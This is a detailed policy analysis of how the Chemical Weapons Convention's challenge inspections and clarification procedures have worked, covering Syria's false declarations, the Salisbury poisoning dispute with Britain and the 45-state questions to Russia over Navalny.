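According to Tucker, states hold back from requesting challenge inspections because of political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear of a retaliatory inspection. Governments rarely explain such decisions, so these reasons have to be tested against what governments have done. By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of violations at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser had requested an inspection.

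Fear of retaliation could plausibly stop a country with many secret sites from requesting an inspection. The blocking rule protects a malicious request almost as well as an honest one, so a state that challenged Russia could expect a request about one of its own laboratories and could not count on 31 votes to stop it. Meier and Kelle warned in 2021 of a tit-for-tat response from Russia that would politicise the dispute further. But the British trials suggest that a well-prepared country can host an inspection without revealing much. Fear of retaliation also can't explain why small states with few military secrets have never made a request.

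Those states may lack the evidence. Most good information about hidden weapons programmes comes from intelligence services, and using it can reveal how they got it, so the countries best able to support a request tend to have the most to lose by making it. In the Washington workshop's fictional case, the American suspicion rests on infrared images, an intercepted telephone call between two plant managers and a tip that a factory worker gave to an American doctor. If the United States described the call in its request, the managers would learn that someone was listening, and describing the tip might endanger the worker. The United States could leave these details out, since it only has to provide "appropriate" information, and a thin request would still be hard to block. But a thin request would be less likely to persuade other governments, and even from bare coordinates the suspected state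 would learn that someone has found the site.

A state with strong evidence might also worry that the inspectors would find nothing. The suspected state does not have to start recording outgoing vehicles until 24 hours after the minimum notice is given, and for the next 24 hours it may be the only party keeping that record. It could take another three days before the inspectors get inside. That is ample time to remove documents, a few flasks of nerve agent or the people who made it. Clearing out a production line would be harder, and traces in drains and soil are difficult to remove completely. An inspection would therefore be a much better test of a factory than of a small laboratory making poison for assassinations. Tucker thought that inspectors were unlikely to find filled munitions but might find a pattern of discrepancies that strongly indicated a violation.

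If inspectors found nothing, the inspected state would almost certainly claim to have been cleared. That claim would be wrong, because the report would cover one site over a few days and would also describe how far the state had cooperated. But the report would still be the only official finding, and the accuser would have to explain why its own intelligence deserved more trust. An inspection could therefore do more harm than good for a government already confident in its accusation. This seems to explain better than fear of retaliation why the United States publicly accused Iran but did not request an inspection.

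Penalties for abuse probably matter much less. After an inspection, the Council must consider whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, whether it should pay some of the costs. The Convention requires states to refrain from unfounded requests, but it does not class an honest mistake as abuse. Governments may worry more about being accused of bad faith than about paying. John Bolton, then a senior US arms control official, complained in January 2002 that some states were portraying the whole procedure as an abuse of political power.

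The last explanation is that states have found other ways to investigate. According to the OPCW, the Secretariat has carried out special missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom over the past decade, none of which was a challenge inspection. In many such cases the victim is in a country that wants the inspectors to come, so the inspectors can take samples without entering the suspect's territory. This explains well why there have been no challenge inspections after attacks and poisonings. But samples from a hospital in Berlin can't show whether there is a secret laboratory in Russia. For suspected production, the main alternatives are to ask the suspected state, wait for an invitation or rely on national intelligence.

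If states hold back, the Secretariat can't act in their place. The Director-General reminded the Council in October 2025 that the Convention does not let the staff start any investigation and that only the States Parties can take decisive action (OPCW, 2025).

### Can an unused right still deter?

A government planning a secret chemical weapons plant has to consider that any of the 192 other members could send inspectors there within days. Winning over a few members of the Council would not protect it, because blocking an inspection takes 31 votes. On this argument, the lack of requests might be a sign of success, if states have decided that hiding a plant is not worth the risk. The argument is hard to confirm or refute, because nobody can count the programmes that never began.

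Deterrence depends on violators believing that some state will request an inspection. Tucker reports that some officials and analysts feared in 2002 that the procedure would lose all political credibility unless states used it soon. More than two decades later, no state has requested a challenge inspection.

Syria is strong evidence on their side. It joined the Convention in 2013 and went on using poison gas. An attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people in April 2018. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, examined the option of a challenge inspection and described it as uncharted territory. No State Party requested one. The right to an inspection plainly did not deter the Assad government, and other governments will have noticed that even this case did not lead to a request. The right may still discourage a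 state with more to lose from exposure, particularly one that would need a large plant. Keeping it available takes little effort, but each serious case that passes without a request makes a future request seem less likely.

### Calls for inspections in Russia

In February 2026, five European governments accused Russia of using epibatidine, a toxin found in dart frogs, to kill Navalny in an Arctic prison two years earlier. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, responded with *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026). The brief urged the United States and its partners to press for an OPCW investigation in Russia, with inspections at suspected chemical weapons facilities. Under Article IX, inspectors could enter those sites without Russia's consent only through a challenge inspection, a term the brief does not use.

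Several European governments, including France, took the milder step of filing a joint clarification request through the Council on 5 March (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026).

Russia would struggle to block an inspection. It would need 31 other governments to vote to stop it within 12 hours, and it attended the Council's July 2025 session only as an observer. Its accusers would have more trouble choosing a site. An inspection of the prison would come years after Navalny's death, and the governments already had laboratory results from his body. Inspecting the suspected weapons programme would make more sense, but the requesting state would need to know where to look. In 2021, Meier and Kelle reported doubts that an inspection could expose illicit activity, even though outsiders knew a lot about the programme and the people running it.

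Russia might also refuse to let the team in, and the OPCW has no means of forcing entry. Refusal would clearly breach Article IX and would be easier to prove than a false answer to a clarification request. Other members could cite it when they asked the Council to act. FDD wants members to suspend Russia's voting rights if it denies access, which would first need 28 votes in the Council. Meier and Kelle feared that such a confrontation could end with Russia threatening to leave the Convention. If it did leave, no State Party would have the right to request an inspection there.

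## How are errors and gaps in chemical declarations queried?

When a state's declaration is late, incomplete or inconsistent, the Secretariat usually asks the state's National Authority about it, without the matter becoming an Article IX dispute. Diplomats in The Hague call these questions "clarification requests" too, but they come from the Secretariat's staff instead of another government, and Article IX's ten-day limit doesn't apply to them. The Secretariat used the same basic method on Syria's chemical weapons declaration, and spent ten years questioning a government that was hiding part of its programme.

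### Late and faulty industry declarations

States must declare the past year's relevant industrial activities by 31 March. The Secretariat can spot a missing declaration by checking which states declared something the year before. In 2025 it asked eight states that had declared activities for 2023 but nothing for 2024 whether they still had anything to declare, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). A state that declares nothing may still be complying, because the Convention does not require a "nil" declaration from a state whose only relevant plant has closed.

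By the end of May 2025, 83 states had declared activities for 2024, and 69 of them, or 83%, had met the deadline. This percentage slightly overstates punctuality because it counts a state as on time if it sent at least part of its declaration by the deadline, and it leaves out states that had not yet sent anything. Seven more states declared over the next ten months, the last of them Kuwait, which was almost a year late. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), that brought the total to 90 states, 21 of them late, which lowers the on-time share to 77%. For 2025, 66 states met the deadline, three fewer than for 2024.

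Most delays seem to come from slow paperwork. Belgium missed the 2025 deadline by one day and Ireland by two. Ten of the 14 states that were late by the end of May had declared within 30 days. In 2007 the Council asked states to warn the Secretariat if they expected difficulties, but only Denmark did so for the 2024 declarations.

Declaring on time isn't much evidence of good conduct either, because these declarations cover industry, not weapons. Russia sent its declaration for 2024 almost three weeks early. Sudan reported five weeks early that it had nothing to declare, but by July 2025 Mauritania, Chad and Benin had asked the Council to obtain clarification from Sudan under Article IX, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026).

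Errors in a declaration can keep inspectors away from a plant. A leaked US cable, Embassy The Hague (2004), summarised a briefing the Secretariat gave delegates in early 2004 on how it handled them. The Secretariat sent a query and took a plant off the list of sites it could inspect if the declaration was unclear about quantities, the plant's address or its years of activity, or if a chemical's name did not match its CAS number, the registry number that identifies each substance. This made some sense, since inspectors need to know where to go and what to look for. But delegates worried that a state could shield a plant from inspection by not replying, and they asked the Secretariat to find out how many plants had dropped off the list in this way.

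The Council's members were then drafting a decision on how quickly states should reply. The draft allowed 90 days, compared with 10 under Article IX. Most delegations were satisfied with this, but Canada and Italy wanted 60 days, and the Secretariat also seemed to prefer a shorter limit because it would disrupt inspection planning less. If the Secretariat queried a plant's address on 1 April, the state would have until 30 June to reply under the draft, or until 31 May under the Canadian and Italian proposal. Inspectors would have to stay away from the plant until the state replied.

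India asked the others to reconsider the word "ambiguities" in the draft, because the treaty uses it in connection with inspections and access. India presumably worried that a clerical query might become grounds for an inspection. A second cable, Embassy The Hague (2004), reported on 19 March that the decision appeared ready for adoption. Later that year the Council noted a document on the status of the Secretariat's queries for 2003, according to another cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*.

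### When the exporter and the importer disagree

States also declare how much of certain scheduled chemicals they imported from and exported to each country. The Secretariat therefore has two records of the same trade, and it calls a mismatch between them a transfer discrepancy.

Suppose one state declares that it exported 120 tonnes of thiodiglycol to a neighbour in 2025, but the neighbour declares that it imported only 80. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas. The Secretariat asks both states to explain the difference, and their officials go through customs records and invoices.

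| Item | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Exporter's figure | 120 |
| Importer's figure | 80 |
| Discrepancy | 40 |
| Shipment that left in December 2025 and arrived in January 2026 | 25 |
| Difference in how the two states counted a solution | 10 |
| Still unexplained | 5 |

The Secretariat can check the late shipment a year later, when the importer's figure for 2026 should be 25 tonnes higher than the exporter's if nothing else differs. The invoice resolves the second discrepancy, which arose because the exporter declared all 20 tonnes of a half-strength solution, while the importer declared only the 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol in it. The last five tonnes are harder to explain, because someone may have mistyped a figure, a trader may have failed to report a purchase, or a buyer may have diverted the chemical to make a weapon.

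In 2004 most delegations did not want the Secretariat to query every remainder like this. Embassy The Hague reported that they opposed a "material balance", an attempt to make the two sides' accounts match in full. The Secretariat was to query only transfers that looked substantively inconsistent and raised a compliance concern. Germany, Italy and the United States pressed the Secretariat hardest to change its methods. This policy saves a lot of work on rounding errors and late shipments, but a patient buyer could exploit it by diverting small amounts at a time. Comparing records also can't reveal a shipment that neither state declared.

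The OPCW's 2025 and 2026 notes on declarations count late submissions, but they give no totals for transfer discrepancies or for replies to the Secretariat's queries. They therefore provide very little evidence of how accurate the declarations are.

### The questions about Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after the poison gas attack on Ghouta. It declared 27 facilities for producing chemical weapons, along with a stockpile that other countries removed and destroyed. The Secretariat verified the destruction of all 27 facilities, but it also found gaps and contradictions in the declaration. In 2014 it set up the Declaration Assessment Team to resolve them.

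The team held repeated rounds of consultations with Syrian officials. When the officials' answers did not explain a gap, the Secretariat reported it as an "outstanding issue", and it eventually reported 26. Several involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. The OPCW reported that seven of the 26 issues had been resolved by March 2026 and 19 were still open.

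In Syria, the Secretariat could use more than letters and meetings. A Council decision and a Security Council resolution in September 2013 created special obligations for Syria, and the Director-General reported on its progress every month. In 2016, the Council also provided for inspections at two sites of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, a Syrian government body. Inspectors finished their eleventh round there on 19 November 2024, according to a report that Guterres (2025) sent to the Security Council in *Letter dated 27 August 2025 from the Secretary-General*. When the Assad government fell 19 days later, the Secretariat still had not obtained a declaration that it could call accurate and complete, despite these extra powers.

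### What visits showed after Assad fell

From March 2025, Syria's new government let the Secretariat's teams visit suspected sites. The OPCW recorded that by July its then Director-General, Fernando Arias, had "no doubt" that the former authorities had "continuously, but unsuccessfully, tried to mislead the Secretariat" about the size of the programme. In the OPCW's *Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025), Arias described the period as "11 years of obstruction".

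The Assad government failed to persuade the Secretariat that its declaration was complete, but it kept the Secretariat from finding much of what was missing. Syria had declared 26 locations related to chemical weapons. The Secretariat now believes more than 100 other locations may have been involved.

The first evidence came from three samples that the team took at one site in April 2025, which contained indicators of nerve agents. In August, inspectors sampled decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent. Four more samples, taken from the same barrels in January 2026, contained a second agent, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

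In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several sites in northern coastal and central Syria. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). According to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council in September that Syria had amended its declaration in June to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites.

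At the same meeting, Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vassily Nebenzya, still blamed the Secretariat for dragging out the process for more than a decade, according to The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026). He also expressed "reasonable doubts" about findings against the Assad government and called for verifiable evidence. But Syria itself has now declared weapons and a factory that the earlier declaration left out, so the Secretariat had good reason to keep asking. The 2026 discoveries don't establish who carried out any particular attack, which is the subject of a separate investigation.

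Cooperation has not shortened the list of outstanding issues. The number of resolved issues was seven in August 2025 and still seven on 29 June 2026, after more than 20 site visits. The new authorities told the Secretariat that they did not know which parts of the programme their predecessors had left undeclared. They can open a building, but they often can't explain what happened in it or where its contents went. The best sources are former weapons experts and the old government's files. Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents by October 2026, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), an article by the Syrian state news agency, SANA.

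Security problems have also slowed the work. In July 2025, air strikes hit central Damascus close to the hotel the inspectors used, and the Secretariat postponed a visit. It pulled its staff out again in March 2026 and sent a new team in early May.

### The 75 missing cylinders

In August 2025, former experts from the Assad government's programme told the Secretariat about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The cylinders could have counted as chemical weapons, so the Secretariat advised the Syrian authorities to keep them safe where they were. The two sides then postponed the inspectors' visit because nobody could guarantee their security.

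On 4 January 2026, Syria sent a note verbale with the information the inspectors needed to travel safely. They arrived on 27 January and found 14 large storage containers, all empty. Syrian officials said the cylinders were gone and they did not know where. The next day, the authorities said that someone had removed the cylinders on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a local scrapyard. The inspectors went to the scrapyard on 29 January and saw parts that might have come from gas cylinders.

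According to these dates, the cylinders had left the base 11 days before Syria sent its note. The officials in charge of the visit may not have known. The OPCW account is consistent with a local commander clearing out what looked like scrap, but also with someone trying to destroy evidence. Syria opened an investigation and had shared preliminary findings by May. Inspectors lost the chance to examine the cylinders intact, even though the government had agreed to the visit and the Secretariat had warned it to protect them. Five months had passed between the tip and the inspectors' arrival.

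### How Syria lost its rights and got them back

The Assad government faced no formal penalty for its false answers until investigators linked it to specific attacks. In April 2020 an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* explains that the Council concluded the earlier declaration could not have covered the whole programme. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons and resolve every outstanding issue, but Syria did none of this.

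In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the OPCW's organs. The Oman Observer reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions. Because the Conference ignores abstentions, the majority was 85%. If abstentions had counted, the motion would have needed 91 votes and failed by four. Syria was still bound by all its obligations and could still attend meetings.

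The Conference had required the Director-General to report that Syria had completed all three measures before the suspension could be lifted. The new government could not do this quickly, because it would have had to resolve issues that it did not understand. In November 2025 the Conference therefore let the Council decide whether to lift the suspension, "taking into account any progress made", and specified that this would not set a precedent. On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Qatar had proposed the decision with 66 co-sponsors, according to the Qatari Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

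The members changed their own condition while 19 issues were still open, and a future violator might conclude that it can regain its rights without a complete declaration. But the members made the change only after Syria had a new government that opened sites and handed over files, and the 90-day measures still bind Syria. Keeping the suspension would have punished the new authorities for their predecessors' lies and given them less reason to cooperate. In November 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, commended their cooperation, according to the SANA report *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

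### Why questions worked so poorly in Syria

An official asked about a wrong registry number can look up the right one and usually has little reason to hide it. The Assad government must have known the answers to many of the Secretariat's questions, but honest answers would have exposed weapons it was hiding and, in some cases, still using. It could give partial or changing explanations for years, and the Secretariat needed time to check each one.

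The Secretariat also had no second record to compare with Syria's. For a shipment between two states, it can compare the exporter's figure with the importer's, but no other state was declaring the contents of Syria's secret stores. The Secretariat had to rely on samples, documents and accounts from people who had worked in the programme, and it got most of these only after the government fell. Such evidence also costs far more to gather than a written reply. By May 2026, contributions and pledges to the trust fund for the Syria missions had reached €64.3 million.

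The questions were still useful because they kept the case open, and the Secretariat never accepted the declaration as complete. The list of unresolved issues probably also helped inspectors decide what to look for once they could visit suspected sites. But the questions did not prevent the sarin attacks on Ltamenah, which took place about three years after the Declaration Assessment Team began its work.

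## What did Russia demand after the Salisbury attack of 2018?

After Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury, Russia demanded samples of the poison, access to the victims and a part in the investigation. It also insisted that Britain should have sent a clarification request under Article IX, paragraph 2, and allowed ten days for an answer. Britain sent no formal request and instead asked the OPCW to check its laboratory findings. The Convention allowed this and gave Russia no right to samples or a joint investigation. But Britain's deadline, which gave Russia about a day to explain itself, had no basis in the Convention either.

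### The attack and the British deadline

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer, Nick Bailey, came into contact with a nerve agent in Salisbury, in southern England. All three survived. The agent was a novichok, one of a series that seem to have come from secret Soviet research, as McLeish explains in *The Skripal case*. Skripal had been an officer in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and had spied for Britain. Russia imprisoned him, then pardoned him in 2010 and released him in a spy swap. Yulia was a Russian citizen visiting from Moscow.

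Britain notified the Secretariat on 8 March, according to the Arms Control Association's *Banned Russian Toxin Used in UK Attack*. The Russian embassy in London kept a chronology of what followed, and Russia's ambassador to the United Nations circulated it there in *Letter dated 19 April 2018 from the Permanent Representative* (Nebenzia, 2018). The chronology is partisan but quotes the British side at length.

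On 12 March the British foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, summoned the Russian ambassador and told him the poison was A-234. He gave Russia until the end of the next day to say whether the Russian state had carried out the attack directly or had lost control of the agent. He also demanded that Russia disclose its whole chemical weapons programme to the OPCW. The prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament that without a credible response, Britain would conclude that Russia had unlawfully used force against it.

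Britain later described its questions in milder terms. On 4 April, the UK delegation to the OPCW said in its *Statement by the Delegation of the United Kingdom* (2018) that Britain had asked how a nerve agent developed by Russia came to be used in Salisbury, and whether Russia had lost control of its stocks. Johnson had offered Russia a narrower choice on 12 March. With either answer, Russia would have admitted having a nerve agent it had never declared. Russia could still deny both, and it did so the next day.

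### What Russia asked for

On 13 March the Russian embassy denied any involvement and demanded samples. In The Hague, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW called the British deadline "absolutely unacceptable" and urged Britain to use paragraph 2 of Article IX immediately (Shulgin, 2018, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*). He said Russia would then have ten days to answer, and warned that it would require material evidence. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov promised that Russia would answer a proper request on time.

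Britain did not send one. On 14 March it expelled 23 Russian diplomats, and Russia expelled 23 British diplomats three days later. Meanwhile, Russia's demands kept growing. The table is based on the embassy's chronology, except for the questions to the Secretariat, which McLeish describes.

| What Russia asked for | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Samples of the poison, as part of a joint investigation | 13 March | Britain refused |
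| Full information on the British investigation | 13 March | Britain did not provide it |
| Consular access to both Skripals | 14 March | Britain refused it for Sergei, as a British citizen, and at first for Yulia because of her condition |
| Meetings with the hospital, the police and the government laboratory at Porton Down | 28 March | Britain did not reply |
| Answers to 41 questions | 30 and 31 March | Britain left most of them unanswered |
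| A joint investigation, as a formal proposal | 31 March | Britain refused, and the Council voted the idea down on 4 April |
| The name of the OPCW team's leader and of the laboratories testing the samples | 1 April | The Director-General declined, citing standard practice |

Russia also drew up questions for France, which it believed was helping with the British investigation. By Nebenzia's count, Russia had asked Britain 47 questions by 18 April and received partial answers to two.

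Russia based its demand for consular access on the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations and a Soviet-era treaty with Britain, not on Article IX. On 11 April, London's police published a statement in which Yulia Skripal declined the Russian embassy's help. The embassy doubted that the words were hers and demanded proof.

### The route Britain took

May wrote to the Director-General on 14 March to ask the Secretariat to verify the British analysis independently. The government made the request formal two days later under Article VIII, paragraph 38(e), which covers technical assistance. Britain said it was following the example of Iraq, which had asked for the same kind of help in 2016 and 2017.

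The OPCW team worked in Salisbury from 21 to 23 March, collecting environmental samples and taking blood from the Skripals and Bailey. A British court had to authorise the blood samples from the Skripals, who were unconscious and could not consent. The team's report of 12 April confirmed the British identification of the chemical. All four laboratories had found it, and the samples contained almost no impurities, according to the UK government's *OPCW Executive Council meeting*.

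Britain took the poison's purity as a sign that a highly sophisticated laboratory had made it, which narrowed the list of suspects but did not identify a country. Russia's *Statement by G.V. Kalamanov and I.V. Rybalchenko* (2018), delivered at the Council on 4 April, argued that any modern laboratory with the right equipment and staff could make such an agent, because the formulas had been in print for years. The head of Porton Down had said the day before that his scientists could not tell where the poison came from. The British case therefore also relied on intelligence about a Russian programme, on Russia's record of killing opponents abroad and on its motive for attacking a defector.

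The Secretariat's task was to identify the substance, and it did not say who had made or used it. Russia was right to insist on this, but it also disputed the identification. Shulgin told the Council on 18 April that the report did not contain a word about novichok. The public summary did leave out the chemical's name, which was in the classified part. But a Russian aide-memoire of the same date, which Nebenzia attached to the same letter, states that the report had identified a member of the "Novichok" family in the Salisbury samples.

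Russia also changed its position on whether Britain could ask for this help. On 13 March Shulgin said it would be "legitimate" for Britain to seek the Secretariat's assistance with an independent laboratory analysis. Three weeks later, in a second *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (2018), he said the Convention had no provision for the Secretariat to verify another state's conclusions. In July 2025, according to the OPCW, Russia itself requested a technical assistance visit under paragraph 38(e).

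### The vote of 4 April

Russia called a special meeting of the Council for 4 April, about a week before the OPCW team's report was due. Russia, China and Iran sponsored a draft decision. Kalamanov, a Russian deputy minister, said that under the draft the Council would ask Russia and Britain to work together in line with the Convention and instruct the Director-General to help with technical cooperation. Both governments also called the plan a joint investigation. Shulgin said the draft allowed for an international team of experts if Britain did not want to work with Russia alone, and he offered to let Britain bring in the United States and Bulgaria.

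Six members voted for the draft, 15 voted against, 17 abstained, two were absent and one was not entitled to vote, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia's proposals at OPCW*. These figures account for all 41 seats. The Russian embassy gives the same figures for votes and abstentions. The draft needed 28 votes, so it would have failed even if everyone who abstained had supported it.

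Press reports disagree about who the six were. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails to Muster Support for Joint Inquiry Into England Spy Poisoning* (2018), a source told Reuters that China, Azerbaijan, Sudan, Algeria and Iran had backed Russia, making six with Russia itself. The Wire's *India Opts to Be Neutral as UK and Russia Continue to Spar* includes Pakistan among the six, possibly because Pakistan had signed a separate joint statement supporting Russia.

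Only 15 of the Council's 41 members voted against the Russian draft, though Johnson declared that the international community had again stood with Britain. Canada called the draft a "time-wasting attempt at legal obfuscation", while Panama urged the two governments to talk. Many members evidently did not want to take sides before the OPCW team had reported, or at all.

### Did Britain have to use Article IX first?

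Russia's case depended on reading paragraph 2 as an obligation. Nebenzia told the Security Council that states must resolve any doubt about compliance through Article IX, and that he knew of no other meaning for the words "shall" and "should". The drafting history counts against his reading, because the negotiators changed "shall" to "should" in paragraph 2, which would have been pointless if the two words meant the same thing.

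Russia had a better argument under paragraph 1 of Article IX, because it says that states "shall consult and cooperate". Consultation was also possible, since Russia was publicly offering it. But paragraph 1 also allows states to meet that duty through the OPCW or the United Nations, and Britain had gone to both.

*Why Russia is wrong to claim that Britain violated the Chemical Weapons*, a legal analysis in The Conversation, argues that paragraph 2 can't be the only remedy, since it would be absurd to make a state under chemical attack send the attacker a question and wait ten days. According to the analysis, the words "whenever possible" leave room for other measures, and ten days is an outer limit because the state asked must answer "as soon as possible". Russia objected when Britain took the matter to the Security Council, but no other Council member agreed that this violated the Convention.

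These arguments are convincing on whether Britain could act without a formal request. The Conversation's last argument is less convincing: Britain had already decided that Russia was probably responsible, so it was asking how Russia was involved, not trying to resolve a doubt about compliance. But whether a state attacked someone with a nerve agent or merely lost control of one is surely a question about compliance.

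Britain gave two accounts of what it had done. According to the Russian chronology, the British ambassador to the OPCW said on 14 March that Article IX does not stop a victim from seeking a rapid response. On the same day, Britain's representative at the Security Council said that summoning the Russian ambassador had been the Article IX procedure. A government can hold both views, but they have different consequences. Paragraph 2 required Russia to answer the summons, by 22 March at the latest, only if it was a clarification request.

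The second account is easier to defend than Russia admitted. Paragraph 2 prescribes no form for a request, so a question put to an ambassador in person could count as one. Russia replied within a day, but only with a denial, which falls short of the information and explanation that paragraph 2 requires. On 4 April, more than three weeks after the summons, Britain was still complaining of no substantive response. If the summons counted, Russia was by then in breach even on its own ten-day timetable. Russia avoided this conclusion by insisting that Britain's ultimatum was not a request.

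A formal note would have removed that excuse. In *Salisbury*, published a week before the vote, Meier (2018) shared the suspicion that Lavrov's offer was a ploy to gain time, but still urged Britain to use Article IX. He preferred the Council route to paragraph 2, under which he thought Russia could be cleared because no further step had to follow. In the Council, a group of experts could have examined what former Soviet scientists had revealed about novichoks, and Russia would have had no veto. If Russia had stonewalled, its denials would have looked weaker. Britain could have imposed sanctions in the meantime.

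Meier was probably too hopeful about the experts. Britain might have needed 28 votes to have them appointed, and only 15 members opposed Russia on 4 April. Members who abstained on the Russian proposal might have supported a British one, but Britain would have had to win over most of them. His case for sending the question is stronger, because that needed no votes and would have had little downside for Britain. The question might not have produced an honest answer, though. When Britain and 44 other states used paragraph 2 in 2021, over Navalny's poisoning, Russia responded with questions of its own.

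Russia could also have used paragraph 2 from the start, but it did not send Britain a request through the Secretariat until 13 April, a month after telling Britain to use that paragraph. On 18 April, five days into the ten allowed for a reply, Shulgin complained that Britain had not answered and seemed to be ignoring the Convention.

### Did Russia have a right to samples or a joint investigation?

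Lavrov claimed that Article IX gives the state receiving a request a right of access to the substance in question. Paragraph 2 does not support this claim, because it requires only the state that receives the request to provide information.

It was not unfair of Russia to demand a sample, since a government accused on the basis of a laboratory result would want to check it, and Shulgin complained that the Secretariat had given the full chemical analysis only to Britain. But Russia did not need a sample to say whether it had made or kept the agent, which was the question it had been asked. Johnson had already told its ambassador which agent Britain had found, and the answer would have been in Russia's own records and laboratories. Handing over samples would also have shown a suspect what evidence the investigators had.

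A joint investigation would have needed Britain's agreement, because paragraph 2 allows such arrangements only by mutual consent. The UK delegation replied that the Convention does not require a victim to investigate jointly with the likely perpetrator, and that doing so would be "perverse". Russia's offer of a wider team partly met this objection, since Britain could have chosen some of the experts. But Russia also said it would recognise only an investigation with "mandatory participation of the Russian side", so it could have discredited any inquiry by walking out.

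### Amesbury, the inquiry and Russia's note of 2026

On 30 June 2018, Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley came into contact with the same nerve agent in Amesbury, near Salisbury. Rowley recovered, but Sturgess died on 8 July. The OPCW made a second technical assistance visit that summer. In September, British prosecutors charged two Russians over the attack on the Skripals, and May told Parliament that both were GRU officers.

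A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for Sturgess's death. She had handled a perfume bottle that Russian agents had used to carry the poison and then thrown away, according to Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, Rampling, in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The inquiry also found that the attempt to kill Skripal had been authorised at the highest level of the Kremlin, according to an opinion piece in The Jakarta Post, *Reckless use of chemical weapons cannot go unchallenged* (2025).

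The inquiry was independent of the British government and could draw on years of police work, so its conclusion carries far more weight than the assessment May announced eight days after the attack. But it is a finding under British law and does not bind Russia or the OPCW.

On 24 February 2026, Russia sent the OPCW another note verbale about Salisbury and Amesbury. Ten days earlier, Britain and four other European governments had accused Russia of killing Navalny. The Secretariat circulated the note at Russia's request, and the Director-General told the Council in March that these matters were for the States Parties and the Council to address. The Council's report of that session lists a Russian note dated 24 February, probably this one, and records only that it was circulated to members (OPCW, March 2026).

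## What happened when 45 states put formal questions to Russia about Navalny?

Russia answered within two days but did not explain how a nerve agent had got into Alexei Navalny's body. It also sent its own questions to Britain, Germany, France, Sweden and the Secretariat, and dismissed their replies as empty. Both sides kept to the ten-day limit for replies throughout October and November 2021, but each accused the other of not answering. The 45 states repeated their questions once and did not take them to the Council.

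### The poisoning and the laboratory findings

Navalny fell ill on 20 August 2020 on a flight from Tomsk, in Siberia, to Moscow. The pilot made an emergency landing at Omsk, where doctors put Navalny on a ventilator and probably saved his life, according to *Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (Maire, 2022), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. Two days later a German air ambulance took him, still in a coma, to the Charité hospital in Berlin.

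The Berlin doctors concluded that Navalny had absorbed a cholinesterase inhibitor. These chemicals, which include farm pesticides and nerve agents, block an enzyme the body needs to switch off nerve signals. On 2 September the German government announced that a military laboratory had identified the poison as a novichok nerve agent. Laboratories in France and Sweden reached the same conclusion.

Germany then asked the Secretariat for technical assistance under Article VIII, paragraph 38(e), as Britain had done after Salisbury. An OPCW team watched hospital staff take blood and urine on 6 September, and two laboratories chosen by the Director-General tested the samples. The laboratories found traces of a cholinesterase inhibitor that resembled the novichoks added to Schedule 1 in 2019. The chemical was not on the Schedules, but it counted as a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion.

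The doctors in Omsk said they found no poison and diagnosed a metabolic disorder. Navalny's lawyers later photographed hospital records that included a Moscow laboratory's cholinesterase reading of 0.47, below the normal minimum of 4.62. That evidence comes from Navalny's side, but it fits the findings of all five foreign laboratories. Maire rejects any suggestion that Navalny was poisoned after he left Omsk.

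The laboratories could not identify the poisoner. Bellingcat, an investigative website, used phone and travel records to argue that a team from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had followed Navalny to Tomsk. The team included doctors and chemical weapons specialists. The allegations raise a serious suspicion, and Maire found them credible, but no court or OPCW body had tested them when the 45 states drew up their questions.

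### Why OPCW experts never went to Russia

On 1 October 2020 Russia asked the Director-General, Fernando Arias, to send experts to study Navalny's test results with Russian specialists. Arias agreed the next day, and by 7 October he was preparing a team. The plan then failed because the two sides did not agree on terms in an exchange of letters that the OPCW (2020) published.

Russia still had samples the Omsk doctors had taken. It wanted Russian and OPCW experts to analyse them together at a laboratory in St Petersburg, using equipment the OPCW would bring. Arias offered to send the samples straight to the OPCW's designated laboratories, as the Secretariat had done for Britain and Germany. He also asked for Navalny's written consent to see his medical records, an agreement on the team's legal immunities, and a visit without journalists.

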